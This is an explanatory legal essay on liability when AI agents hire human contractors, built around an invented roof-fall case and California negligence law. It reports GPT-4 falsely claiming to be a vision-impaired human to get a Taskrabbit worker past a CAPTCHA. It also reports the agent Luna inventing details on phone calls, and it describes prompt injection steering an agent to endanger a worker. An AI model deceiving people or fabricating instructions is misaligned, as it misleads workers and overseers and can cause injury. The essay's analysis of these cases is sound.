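# Who owes a duty of care when an AI agent hires and directs human contractors

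## How AI agents hire people, and what a duty of care is

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, sending messages, filling in forms and spending money. Since early 2026, some marketplaces have let agents hire people. An agent can write a job post, choose someone to do the job, tell that person where to go and pay them at the end, sometimes without anyone at the company that runs the agent reading the instructions. Many of the jobs are done in the physical world, and the people doing them can get hurt.

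A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure people one could foreseeably harm. Drivers owe one to pedestrians, and employers owe one to their staff. Software owes no such duty because it is not a legal person. Nobody can sue it, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. When an AI agent sends someone into danger, any obligation to protect that person must therefore fall on the people and companies involved with the agent.

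The idea of software enlisting a human is slightly older than the market for it. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) recounts a 2023 test by the Alignment Research Center in which OpenAI's model GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-job site Taskrabbit and got the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 falsely claimed to be a human with a vision impairment.

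### A booking from start to finish

Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a marketplace built for AI agents, on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes the site as much like Taskrabbit, except that the client is software.

An agent can connect to RentAHuman through a programming interface, to which any program can send requests, or through a server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. Installing the server takes a one-line command. The agent can then open its own account with a name and an email address, without a human operator, according to RentAHuman's documentation for the server. Alternatively, a person can link the agent to a human account by typing a pairing code into the site. One installation can hold several identities, and the agent can create new ones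 and switch between them. The type of account could matter a good deal after an accident, because a paired account can be traced to a person, while a self-registered one may be traceable only to an email address and whatever card paid the bill.

The agent then posts the job, which the site calls a bounty. It supplies a title, a description, an estimate of the hours, a price and the number of people needed, from one to 500. RentAHuman's examples are fetching a package from a post office for $35 and holding promotional signs in Times Square for $75. None of the fields in those examples concerns hazards, training or equipment, so the agent would have to put any warning, such as one about a wet roof, in the free text.

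The agent reads applications to its job post and accepts or rejects them. It can also find workers without posting a job, by searching profiles by skill and hourly rate, starting a conversation with one person, or using a tool that creates the job and assigns the worker in a single step. Direct bookings begin as "confirmed", with no pending stage in which someone could review them.

A standard account then gets a link to a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, and the payment goes into escrow, where an intermediary holds it until the work is finished. Enterprise accounts skip the upfront checkout and pay after they confirm completion. The checkout may be the only point at which a human on the hiring side sees the job before it starts, so an enterprise account's job may start without any human on that side having seen it.

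The agent and the worker can exchange messages during the job. RentAHuman emails workers about new messages, but to prevent spam it sends each person at most one such email every four hours. On a job with a three-hour deadline, if the agent's second message told the worker not to go up, the worker might not see it until the job was over.

The worker then sends proof. Becher reports that this is typically a photograph with a timestamp or location data, which the agent checks before releasing payment. Proof requirements vary widely. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, audited 779 listings, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found that 37.1% required a photo, 26.6% a video and 30.9% something that identified the worker. Such proof shows that the job was done, but little about how it was done. If the photograph can only be taken from a dangerous spot,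 the worker has to stand there to get paid.

When the agent approves the work, the worker gets the money. If the agent does nothing, the money can still go to the worker automatically. In the documentation's example, a job due on 1 April pays out on 3 April. If the work is unsatisfactory, the agent can open a dispute, which freezes the escrow until the site's administrators review it. RentAHuman gives agents a tool for cancelling a job but none for reporting an injury.

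### Hiring through ordinary platforms

An agent can hire people without a marketplace built for agents. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, gave an agent called Luna a corporate credit card, internet access and up to $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. Luna also had a phone number and a view through the security cameras, according to Blooloop. It found painters for the walls on the review site Yelp, sent an inquiry, gave them instructions over the phone, paid them afterwards and left a review, according to Andon Labs' account in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*. Luna had earlier tried Taskrabbit and attempted to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it had trouble with the menu for choosing a country.

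The phone calls are more worrying than the Afghan painter. When NBC News called Luna before the shop opened, the voice system said that tea had been ordered from a particular supplier, though the shop does not sell tea. Luna later wrote that it struggles with "fabricating plausible-sounding details under conversational pressure", and Andon Labs stopped using the voice system to communicate with it. Luna had given painters their instructions by phone, and a made-up detail about a ladder or a power supply would do more damage than one about tea.

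*AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, covers the same shop. It lists misinformation, privacy concerns and operational trouble as harms, but not bodily injury.

The official integrations between chatbots and gig platforms differ in how much they leave to the person. Under the one Taskrabbit (2026) announced in April, Anthropic's model Claude checks whether a service is available nearby and produces a link, and the user decides whether to book. The listing for Anthropic's *Taskrabbit Booking Assistance* shows three tools, none of which makes a booking. According to *Airtasker launches ChatGPT booking for local services* (Tarre, 2026), Airtasker, an Australian competitor, went further in August 2026. It lets ChatGPT post the task, compare the offers and hire someone inside the chat, while Airtasker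 still handles payment. A person is still typing in that chat, but an agent that can operate a web browser, as Luna could, may use the ordinary website instead of the official integration.

### How much work there is

RentAHuman's largest numbers count people who signed up rather than completed jobs. The site's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, claims more than 787,000 profiles. In March, Becher reported over 590,000 registered workers and 11,300 active bounties, and Tani told her that more than 5,500 jobs had been fulfilled, or roughly one for every hundred registered workers.

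Even the count of bounties probably overstates activity on the site. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded every public listing on 20 February for *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* and got 303 posts, while the front page advertised 12,049 "total bounties". The 303 posts had 12,049 places in total, since a single post can ask for 500 people to follow a social media account. Requesters had marked 37 posts as completed, but 35 of those showed no places filled. A reporter who tried the site that month earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026).

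By the end of May little had changed. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 listings. Of two rival marketplaces, one had a single listing and the other had none. Most of the posters were apparently people, since 676 listings carried a "human" label and 72 an agent or bot label. But nobody verifies the labels, and Mehta and Deshkumar had traced about a third of the posts in their data to software channels. In October, Liteplo told Pérez Colomé that humans "who run or use agents" post most of the listings (*Hire a human*, 2026). The jobs in that article are mild. An artist in Budapest paid $70 for someone to hold a sign for two hours, and a requester in Porto paid €9 for someone to walk in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes.

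This market is small, and a good part of it is publicity, but the question of injury already matters because nearly half of the listings in the May audit (48.5%) required the worker to do something in the physical world. The share was 75.0% among listings with an agent or bot label and 44.7% among those with a human label. YeckehZaare treats that gap as a hypothesis, since the 72 agent listings came from only 20 displayed names and 30 of those listings were research fieldwork. Still, the gap is what one would expect, because software can do computer work itself and needs people mainly for physical tasks.

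### The roof job

One invented case will serve from here on.

A property company runs an AI agent to handle maintenance at its rental houses. The company bought the software from one firm, which built it on another firm's model. After a night of storms, a manager gives the agent a budget and tells it to have the damage at a two-storey house documented for the insurer that day. Nobody at the company looks at what the agent does next.

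The agent posts a job on a marketplace, offering $60 to someone who will climb onto the roof, photograph the storm damage and upload the pictures within three hours. The post does not mention that the roof is still wet, require training or safety equipment, or include the name or number of a person to call. Several people apply, and the agent accepts one who lives nearby and has never worked on a roof. The platform holds the $60.

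The worker arrives with a borrowed ladder, sees that the shingles are wet and that an hour and a half is left, and climbs. Near the ridge, the worker slips, falls to the ground and breaks a leg. The worker will need an operation and will be without work for some months. The $60 is not released because the worker did not take the required photographs.

### Five parties, and two words to be careful with

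The property company is the *deployer*, the person or company that runs the AI agent and for whom it acts. The two technology firms are *developers*, one of the agent software and one of the model. The marketplace is the *platform*, through which the worker is found, booked and paid. The *AI agent* gave every instruction but cannot owe anyone a legal duty. The person hired is the *worker*, a term that does not imply any particular legal status here.

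One company can fill several of these roles. Andon Labs set up Luna and runs the shop, so it is both the developer of the agent software and its deployer, while Anthropic provided the model. A small business that rents a finished agent is only a deployer.

"Agent" and "principal" have different meanings in law and computer science. In the law of agency, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. What the agent does within its authority can bind the principal. An estate agent is an everyday example. Computer scientists use "agent" for software that takes actions, whether or not anyone has agreed to anything. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, use "principal" for whoever gives the system an objective. The legal and technical meanings are easy to confuse when software hires people. *The AI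 Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises the possibility that the AI and the human who takes the job might both count as "agents" in the legal sense, with tasks passing down a chain of command. Calling the software an agent does not settle that question. From here on, "AI agent" always means the software, and "deployer" replaces "principal".

### Negligence

Most claims for accidental injury in common-law countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, are negligence claims. The injured person has to prove four things to win.

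The first is **duty**, meaning that the defendant owed this person reasonable care. A duty can exist without a contract. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could owe a duty to a consumer who had bought nothing from it. In the roof job, the fact that a developer or platform never hired the worker does not by itself rule out a duty. But foreseeable harm is not always enough to create one, and courts are slower to find a duty where the defendant merely failed to prevent a danger that someone else created.

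**Breach** means that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken in its place. American judges sometimes put this as a formula, which Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an untrained person on a wet pitched roof has a one in a hundred chance of a serious fall, and that a serious fall costs $60,000. Then P × L is $600. If a drone operator would have charged $250 for the same pictures, $190 more than the worker's fee, sending the worker up was careless. Waiting for the roof to dry would have cost less still. Courts seldom have real numbers to put in, and courts outside America tend to weigh the same considerations without the algebra.

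**Causation** has two parts. The worker must show that the injury would not have happened but for the breach, and that it is the sort of harm that made the conduct careless. A fall from a wet roof easily meets the second part, but the first can be harder to prove. If the worker complains that the post gave no warning about the wet roof, the defendant will answer that the worker saw the wet shingles and climbed anyway, so a warning would have changed nothing. That answer does not apply if the complaint is that nobody should have offered the job to an untrained person.

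The last requirement is **damage**, an actual loss of a kind the law compensates. A broken leg counts, along with the resulting medical bills and lost earnings, but a near miss does not, however careless the instruction was. In most places, a worker who was also careless still recovers some compensation, reduced by their share of the blame.

A company can be liable in two ways. *Direct liability* is for its own carelessness, such as letting software post jobs at height without anyone checking them. *Vicarious liability* is for someone else's wrong, because of the company's relationship to that person. The standard case is an employer's liability for an employee's carelessness at work. If a human dispatcher on the property company's payroll had sent the worker up that roof, the company could be vicariously liable, and the worker would not need to prove any fault in how it trained or supervised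 the dispatcher. If an AI agent had sent the worker instead, vicarious liability would be doubtful, because software that is not a person cannot commit a wrong for which the company could be liable.

The worker's own status matters at least as much. An employee who is hurt on the job can usually claim workers' compensation, an insurance scheme that pays without proof of anyone's fault; in most American states the employee gives up the right to sue the employer for negligence in exchange. An independent contractor, whom the law treats as running his or her own business, generally falls outside the scheme and has to prove all four elements against somebody. The contractor also starts from a weaker position, because courts tend to assume that people in business for themselves know the dangers of their own trade. (How courts tell the two apart is a matter for the section on the deployer.)

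Luna has hired both employees and contractors for its shop. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the two full-time staff Luna hired, with guaranteed pay and legal protections. Luna hired the painters through Yelp for a single job. If a shop assistant fell off a ladder while following Luna's instructions, they would probably file an insurance claim, but a painter who had the same accident might well need a lawyer to seek compensation.

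The roof worker is almost certainly in the painter's position, or a worse one, since a painter at least has a trade. It is less clear who owed this worker a duty of care. The property company hired somebody for a dangerous task and stood to benefit from it, but no human there asked for anyone to climb. The platform carried the job post, took the application and held the money, but it will say that it only lists jobs and handles payments. The firm that sold the agent software could have made it stop and ask a human before it sent anyone up a roof. The firm behind the model will reply that its product writes text for millions of users and that it knew nothing about this house. Nobody forced the worker to climb. Several parties can each owe a duty over the same fall, and a court can divide the damages among those that breached theirs.

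## Whose act it is when an AI agent gives an instruction

If the roof worker sues, the property company will probably first point out that nobody at the company told anyone to climb. That is true, but it helps the company only if the instruction was someone else's act.

### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

The AI agent owes the worker no duty because it is not a legal person, meaning someone or something that can have rights and obligations. Humans are legal persons, and so are companies, by statute, but no legal system gives AI agents that status. An AI agent also has no insurance, and the money it spends belongs to whoever funded the account.

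American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of agency law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Under its commentary, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", much as animals are. One court has treated a dog as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery, and another has held that nobody can sue a dog. *Law-Following AI* points out that even the laws that protect animals do so by putting duties on people.

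Air Canada argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, and he took the airline to the tribunal. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay $812.02. The decision concerned a small claim about money and does not bind courts elsewhere, but a company that blames its AI agent for a contractor's injury would be making much the same argument.

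### Who is party to the contract

American legislatures dealt with contracts made by software long before AI agents could hire anyone. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which West Virginia's code includes as *Automated transaction*, allows a person to make a contract with an "electronic agent". The person must take an action that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will cause the software to complete the deal. Accepting a job on RentAHuman seems to meet these conditions. Two programs can also make a contract with each other, even if no human knew about it or read the terms.

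The Act's drafters had simpler software in mind, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* treats it as covering today's AI agents too. The property company would therefore struggle to get out of the agreement by proving that nobody there had read the job post.

Section 14 does not settle whose contract it is. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, an Iranian lawyer who signed up to RentAHuman as a worker lists the candidates: the developer who built the agent, the company that owns the account, and the platform. In the roof job, the best candidate is the property company, which opened the account, supplied the budget and wanted the photographs. The developers had no interest in the house. The platform could be a party if its terms said so, but platforms usually write their terms to avoid that.

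The worker does not need a contract to sue for negligence. But several of the deployer's duties depend on who hired the worker, and we can tell that from whose contract it was.

### The instruction or the deployment

Ayres and Balkin (2024) make the fullest argument about attribution for injuries in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended. AI agents do not have intentions as humans do, so a company might escape those rules by giving the work to software. To prevent this, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind the software to objective standards, which are based on what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of anyone's intent. The law sometimes uses more lenient, subjective standards to protect human freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for libel must show that the speaker knew the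 statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people would be afraid to speak. Software does not feel that fear, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give its users the benefit of the more lenient standard.

Negligence is already an objective standard, so the roof worker needs only the part of this argument that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. How much this principle helps the worker depends on which act a court examines.

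Suppose the property company had tested its agent for months and tried to confine it to harmless errands, but the agent posted the roof job anyway. A court could treat the instruction as the company's own, and the worker would win because the instruction was careless. Or the court could ask whether the company was careless in choosing, setting up and supervising the agent. Perhaps it was not, in which case the worker would lose. Ayres and Balkin endorse both kinds of liability, but their rule against lighter duties favours the first approach, since a company is liable for a human dispatcher's careless order however well it trained the dispatcher.

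The Restatement's word "instrumentalities" does not settle the question. A car is its driver's instrument, but a driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning has not been negligent. A worker's lawyer should therefore argue that both the instruction and the deployment of the agent were careless. In the roof job as it happened, the company let the agent hire people and checked nothing, so the worker has a good case on both claims.

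### The responsibility gap

The strongest objection to all this is that the deployer neither wrote the instruction nor could have foreseen it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Joshua Krook explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Matthias started from the ordinary case, in which a manufacturer answers for defects in its product. But nobody, including the manufacturer, can fully predict what a learning machine will do, so the manufacturer lacks the control that would justify blaming it. Society must then either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

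Krook applies this to AI agents that hire people. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it recruits workers on the freelance site Fiverr to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not know they are part of one. Krook considers, in five scenarios, whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would each be criminally liable. Liability is clear in one of the 20 outcomes, depends on what someone knew, intended or neglected in ten, and is absent in nine.

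Those nine are less alarming for the roof worker than they look. Five of them concern the AI agent itself, which Krook does not want to make liable. He is also counting crimes, most of which require a guilty mind, whereas negligence does not.

Negligence requires foreseeable harm, though, and Krook expects this requirement to cause problems. According to JURIST's commentary, an agent with a broad goal can produce an instruction that its deployer "never wrote, never reviewed, and could not have predicted".

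For most injuries, a defendant can be liable without being able to foresee exactly how the harm would happen, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an explosion that nobody could have expected. The House of Lords held the defendant liable because it was foreseeable that a child could burn himself on a lamp.

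The property company's manager asked for same-day evidence of storm damage to a two-storey house, and sending someone up a ladder is an obvious and cheap way to get it. A fall is the general kind of harm one would expect, even though the company could not have predicted the $60 fee, the deadline or the particular worker. Krook himself accepts that users can foresee the steps a task normally involves.

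The rule's weakness is that the result can depend on how broadly a court describes the kind of harm. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, a cover slipped into a vat of very hot liquid, and an unknown chemical reaction made the liquid erupt over a worker. The employer could have foreseen a burn from a splash, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different sort of accident and found the employer not liable. Lawyers for deployers will argue for similarly narrow descriptions of the harm.

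A company's defence that it could not have foreseen the danger should sometimes succeed. If the manager had asked for quotes on new carpets and the agent had sent a person onto the roof, the company could fairly say that it had no reason to think about falls. That defence will weaken over time, because what a reasonable person should foresee depends partly on common knowledge about AI agents. It will weaken faster for a company that has seen its own agent go wrong. After Luna invented a tea order on the phone, Andon Labs could hardly have argued that the agent's next fabrication was unforeseeable.

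So the gap exists, but it is much narrower in negligence than in criminal law. Herbosch (2025) similarly argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI agents call for targeted changes to tort law, which covers negligence, rather than a new system. For instance, courts already deal with uncertain causes in medical cases where nobody can be sure how a treatment affected a patient's recovery.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

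California has barred the simplest version of the objection by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which the governor approved on 13 October 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It is now *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". If the roof worker sued in California, the statute would apply to the property company and both technology firms. It would apply to the platform only if the platform had itself developed, modified or used the AI.

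Under the statute, the worker must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that an early version might shut out evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The Senate then added a clause that expressly preserves all three. The final text is hard to reconcile with TechNet's continued warnings of strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

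The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) calls the bill "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the defence. It gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for driverless cars without testing it properly around construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and hits a pedestrian. The company is liable because road closures are common and it should have tested for them, and nobody has to show that the company could have predicted the car would accelerate.

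Courts will still have to separate the banned argument from the permitted one, since "nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do" resembles both. The sensible line is probably the one from *Hughes*. A defendant may show that this kind of injury was unforeseeable, but not merely that the software chose the instruction by itself.

### Anonymous deployers, chains of agents and manipulation

If the roof job had come from an account the AI agent opened for itself, the law would still attribute the instruction to whoever ran the agent, but the worker might never find that person. Krook adds that without the logs, nobody could show whether the agent had followed its instructions or departed from them. He expects the authorities in a criminal case to pursue the worker, as the only person they can identify. In an injury case, the worker is the victim and would have to trace the payment records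 or look for another defendant. One remedy he discusses is to tie every agent's actions to an identified human, which a marketplace could do by barring unidentified accounts from hiring.

Agents can also hire through other agents. Suppose the property company's agent had passed the job to an inspection broker's agent, which then hired the worker. There would probably be two contracts, one between the companies and one between the broker and the worker. The order to climb would be the broker's, because its agent gave it. The property company could still be at fault for its own part, such as imposing the deadline or choosing a bad broker. If the property company's agent had instead started its own helper agents, the company would be the deployer of them all. Krook warns that groups of agents can behave in ways that none of them would alone, and that it becomes hard to find any one developer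 responsible when several companies' models are involved. It is therefore important to record each handover.

The third hard case is manipulation. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its deployer. A tenant with a grudge might use one to make the agent send a stranger onto the roof. The tenant would be liable if someone could prove what they did. Criminal law has long dealt with people who do harm through an unwitting person. Krook cites *Saunders and Archer*, an old English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave some to their child. The court convicted him of the child's murder.

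The property company would argue that the tenant's act broke the chain of causation. AB 316 does not bar that argument, because the company would be blaming a human and not the software. But courts are reluctant to accept it where the defendant should have guarded against this sort of interference, and prompt injection is a well-known weakness. Krook would let developers rely on a similar excuse only when an attack was sophisticated, since otherwise they would benefit from having weak safeguards. The excuse should not be easier for deployers to use than for developers.

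### Legal personality and compulsory insurance

Some writers would rather make the AI agent a legal person. Powell notes that the Restatement's commentary describes programs as instruments only "at present". He argues that its drafters were thinking of software that follows fixed rules, whereas newer systems can respond to events that nobody planned for. Companies are also legal persons, and they have no minds of their own. Krook describes a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein in which a user's agents would together form an "A-corp" that could make contracts, hold money and go bankrupt. An injured worker would then have a fund to claim against, and might not need to work out which human had been careless.

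However, unless the law set a minimum for the fund, deployers would have an incentive to keep it small, and the roof worker could end up with a judgment against an entity that owns $200. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes a warning that legal personality could let those who profit from AI escape liability for the harm it does. Krook points out that fines and bans would not achieve much either, because a user can start a new copy of the agent.

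Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), looks at two thousand years of nonhuman legal persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent with legal personality but no such officeholder would lack what made the older arrangements work.

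Legal personality may also be unnecessary. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that attributing an agent's conduct to people and companies serves the practical purpose that personality is meant to serve. The law firm Jones Walker, summarising the article, cites a case over harm allegedly involving an AI system. The court let several claims proceed without first deciding whether the system was a person.

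Compulsory insurance is the better idea, and it does not require the agent to be a legal person. Most countries require cars to be insured, although cars are not legal persons. A similar rule could require proof of cover before an account can be used to hire anyone for physical work, so that an injured worker would be paid even if the deployer had no money. A shared fund could compensate workers when the deployer is anonymous, as Britain's Motor Insurers' Bureau does for people hurt by untraced drivers.

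One objection to this too is that ordinary liability insurance pays only when the insured is liable, so courts would still need the attribution rules. Insurers would also have few past claims on which to base prices. The premium might exceed the pay for a harmless job like holding a sign, though the rule could exempt such jobs. Until a legislature acts, a deployer can at least ask its insurer whether its existing policy covers people hired by software.

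### What to record before an agent may hire

A deployer can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down four things before its agent hires anyone.

The first item to record is the legal name of the company or person behind the account who will answer a claim, not the agent's display name. The platform should hold this name, and the worker should see it in the job post. If several companies are involved, the record should show which of them is hiring.

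The second is the authority given to the agent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think that agency law fits software badly but treat it as a useful list of problems to solve, including how to set the limits of authority. They imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, without mentioning couriers. The assistant has implied authority to choose any method that he or she reasonably believes the boss would accept. An AI agent told to "document the damage" must also choose a method, and it may tell a contractor to use a ladder. The record should therefore list what the agent may arrange and what it may not arrange without approval. The company should build those limits into the software where it can, and keep the original instruction and the agent's messages. A limit that a worker had no way of knowing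 about is unlikely to defeat the worker's claim.

The third is the spending limit, per job and in total, which affects safety as well as cost. If the property company had capped each job at $100, its agent could not have hired the $250 drone operator, and a court might take the cap as evidence that the company had not budgeted enough for a safe option.

The last is the responsible person, a named human whom the worker can reach during the job and who has authority to stop it. The agent should not hire anyone unless someone is willing to be named. The record should give that person's own name, not just a team such as "the maintenance team", along with a phone number, the hours they are on duty and a substitute for other times.

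## What the deployer owes the worker under negligence law

Even if a court treats the AI agent's instruction as the property company's own, the company can still argue that someone who hires an independent contractor is usually not liable when the contractor gets hurt on the job.

### Why hirers are usually not liable

California has an unusually detailed line of cases on this rule, which lawyers there name after Franklin Privette, the defendant in one of them. Privette, a schoolteacher with some rental properties, hired a roofing firm for one of the properties after checking its references, licence and insurance. The crew ran short of hot tar, and the foreman told an employee, Jesus Contreras, to carry ten five-gallon buckets of it up a ladder. Contreras fell and the tar burned him. He claimed workers' compensation and also sued Privette.

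In *Privette v. Superior Court*, Contreras, a contractor's employee, sought damages from Privette, who had hired the contractor. Contreras relied on the doctrine of "peculiar risk", under which a person who orders inherently dangerous work can be liable if the contractor does it carelessly and injures others. Judges had created the doctrine so that bystanders and neighbours would be compensated even if the contractor had no money. Justice Kennard (1993) wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that a contractor's employees could not use it, because workers' compensation already covered them. Allowing the claim could have made Privette, who had done nothing wrong, liable for more than the contractor whose foreman sent Contreras up the ladder.

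Later decisions turned this into a general presumption that a hirer hands over responsibility for safety along with the work. In *Gonzalez v. Mathis*, Justice Groban (2021) gives four reasons for it. Hirers usually have no right to control how a contractor works. Contractors can include the cost of precautions and insurance in their price, and can get workers' compensation cover. People also tend to hire contractors for their expertise, so the contractor should be the better judge of what is safe.

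The presumption protects some careless hirers too. In California, an injured worker cannot overcome it just by proving that the hirer chose an incompetent contractor or broke a workplace safety regulation. It also applies to contractors who work alone and have no workers' compensation insurance. So the complaint that nobody should have offered a roof job to an untrained person may fail in California, even though it looks strong under ordinary negligence principles.

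The four reasons for the presumption fit an AI agent's one-off job badly. The agent may specify the method as well as the result. It often sets the price, and a worker who accepts $60 has little chance to add the cost of a harness. Someone who does odd jobs through an app is unlikely to have bought workers' compensation insurance and may have no expertise. This last point matters most, because California's courts now justify the presumption mainly by the contractor's greater ability to do the work safely. A worker's lawyer could argue that the company had nobody competent to delegate to. But the same courts kept the presumption for solo contractors without insurance, even though one of the original reasons for it no longer applied, so a worker would be unwise to rely on that argument alone.

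### Retained control

The main exception is for retained control, meaning any power the hirer keeps over how the work is done. The American Law Institute covers it in a chapter on hirers in its Restatement (Third) of Torts, which it adopted in May 2011, according to Day on Torts' *ALI Adopts Restatement Provision on Liability of Those Who Hire Independent Contractors* (2011). Under section 56, a hirer owes no duty over how the contractor does the work, except to use reasonable care in exercising any control it has kept.

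American states disagree about whether a contractor's employees can rely on this exception. In *Hooker v. Department of Transportation*, Justice Brown (2002) found that North Dakota let them sue over any careless use of retained control. Utah let them sue only if the hirer had taken an active part in how the work was done, and courts in Kentucky and Minnesota had barred such suits entirely.

Brown chose a rule close to Utah's. A hirer is liable if its use of control "affirmatively contributed" to a worker's injury. Paul Hooker operated a crane for a contractor that was building an overpass for Caltrans, California's transport department. The overpass was 25 feet wide and the crane took up 18 feet with its stabilising legs out, so Hooker pulled the legs in to let other vehicles pass. When he swung the boom without putting them out again, the crane tipped over and killed him. Caltrans had the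 power to stop unsafe work, and its senior representative on the site had seen operators pull in the legs and knew this made the cranes unstable. The court still ruled for Caltrans, because Caltrans had only allowed the dangerous practice.

Lower courts struggled with that phrase, and Justice Cuéllar tried to clarify it in *Sandoval v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2021). Martin Sandoval, an electrical parts specialist, was helping a contractor inspect equipment at Qualcomm's San Diego campus. Qualcomm's staff switched off the circuit due for inspection, made sure the contractor's president knew which others were live, and left. The president then had an assistant unbolt the cover of an adjacent live circuit so that he could get photographs for a different inspection. He told no one else that the circuit was live. Sandoval's metal tape measure set off an electrical explosion that burned about a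 third of his body. A jury awarded him more than $7 million and put 46% of the fault on Qualcomm, 45% on the contractor and 9% on Sandoval. The Supreme Court reversed the verdict, so Qualcomm owed him nothing.

Cuéllar requires the worker to prove three things. First, the hirer kept enough authority over the agreed work to limit the contractor's freedom to do it in their own way. Second, the hirer used that authority, for example by giving directions or by leading the contractor to rely on it. Third, the hirer's use of authority contributed to the injury, either by inducing the dangerous act or by adding a danger of its own. Failing to prevent someone else's mistake is not enough. Proving all three establishes only that the hirer owed a duty, so the worker must still prove the rest of the negligence claim.

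AI agents could meet this test more often than human clients do. A homeowner rarely tells a roofer where to put each foot, but an agent can easily send a new instruction every minute. Suppose an agent checks photographs as they arrive and tells the worker to move nearer the ridge for a better angle. If the worker slips while moving, the agent has directed how the work was done and induced the movement that caused the fall. The messages will also be in a log, so nobody will have to rely on memory to prove what the agent told the worker.

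An agent's promises can also make its deployer liable. The court accepted in *Hooker* that a hirer who promises a safety measure and carelessly fails to provide it should be liable for the resulting injury. Luna, the agent that ran a shop, made up plausible details on the phone. If an agent like that invented a colleague who was coming to hold the ladder, the worker might climb it relying on that help.

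If the agent only received photographs of wet shingles and said nothing, the deployer would be in much the same position as Caltrans. This gives deployers a bad incentive to keep their agents silent about danger. Cuéllar defends the rule because hirers who interfere with experts can make the work more dangerous. That is a sensible worry about electrical engineers, but it makes little sense for someone who has never been on a roof, since a warning from the agent may be the only safety advice that person gets.

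Deployers should not respond by telling their agents to keep quiet. Other states' rules are less favorable to hirers, and some work-safety statutes impose duties towards contractors regardless of negligence law. California's rule also lets a hirer keep the right to inspect or stop the work and make suggestions without taking on this duty, so appointing a responsible person who can call off the job does not by itself make the deployer liable.

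### Hazards the worker could not have found

A landowner can also be liable for failing to warn a contractor about a hidden danger. In the 1950s, Ray Kinsman built and took down scaffolding at Unocal's oil refinery in Wilmington, California. He breathed in dust from asbestos insulation that other trades were installing and removing. Years later he developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. A jury found Unocal 15% at fault and awarded more than $3 million against it.

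The Supreme Court of California established the exception in *Kinsman v. Unocal Corporation* (2005), though it sent the case back for a new trial because the jury instructions had not been clear enough. A landowner may be liable if it knew or should have known of a hidden hazard that was already there, the contractor did not know of it and could not reasonably have discovered it, and the landowner gave no warning. The landowner need not have hidden the hazard on purpose. Cuéllar adds that the exception covers visible hazards whose danger people cannot reasonably recognise.

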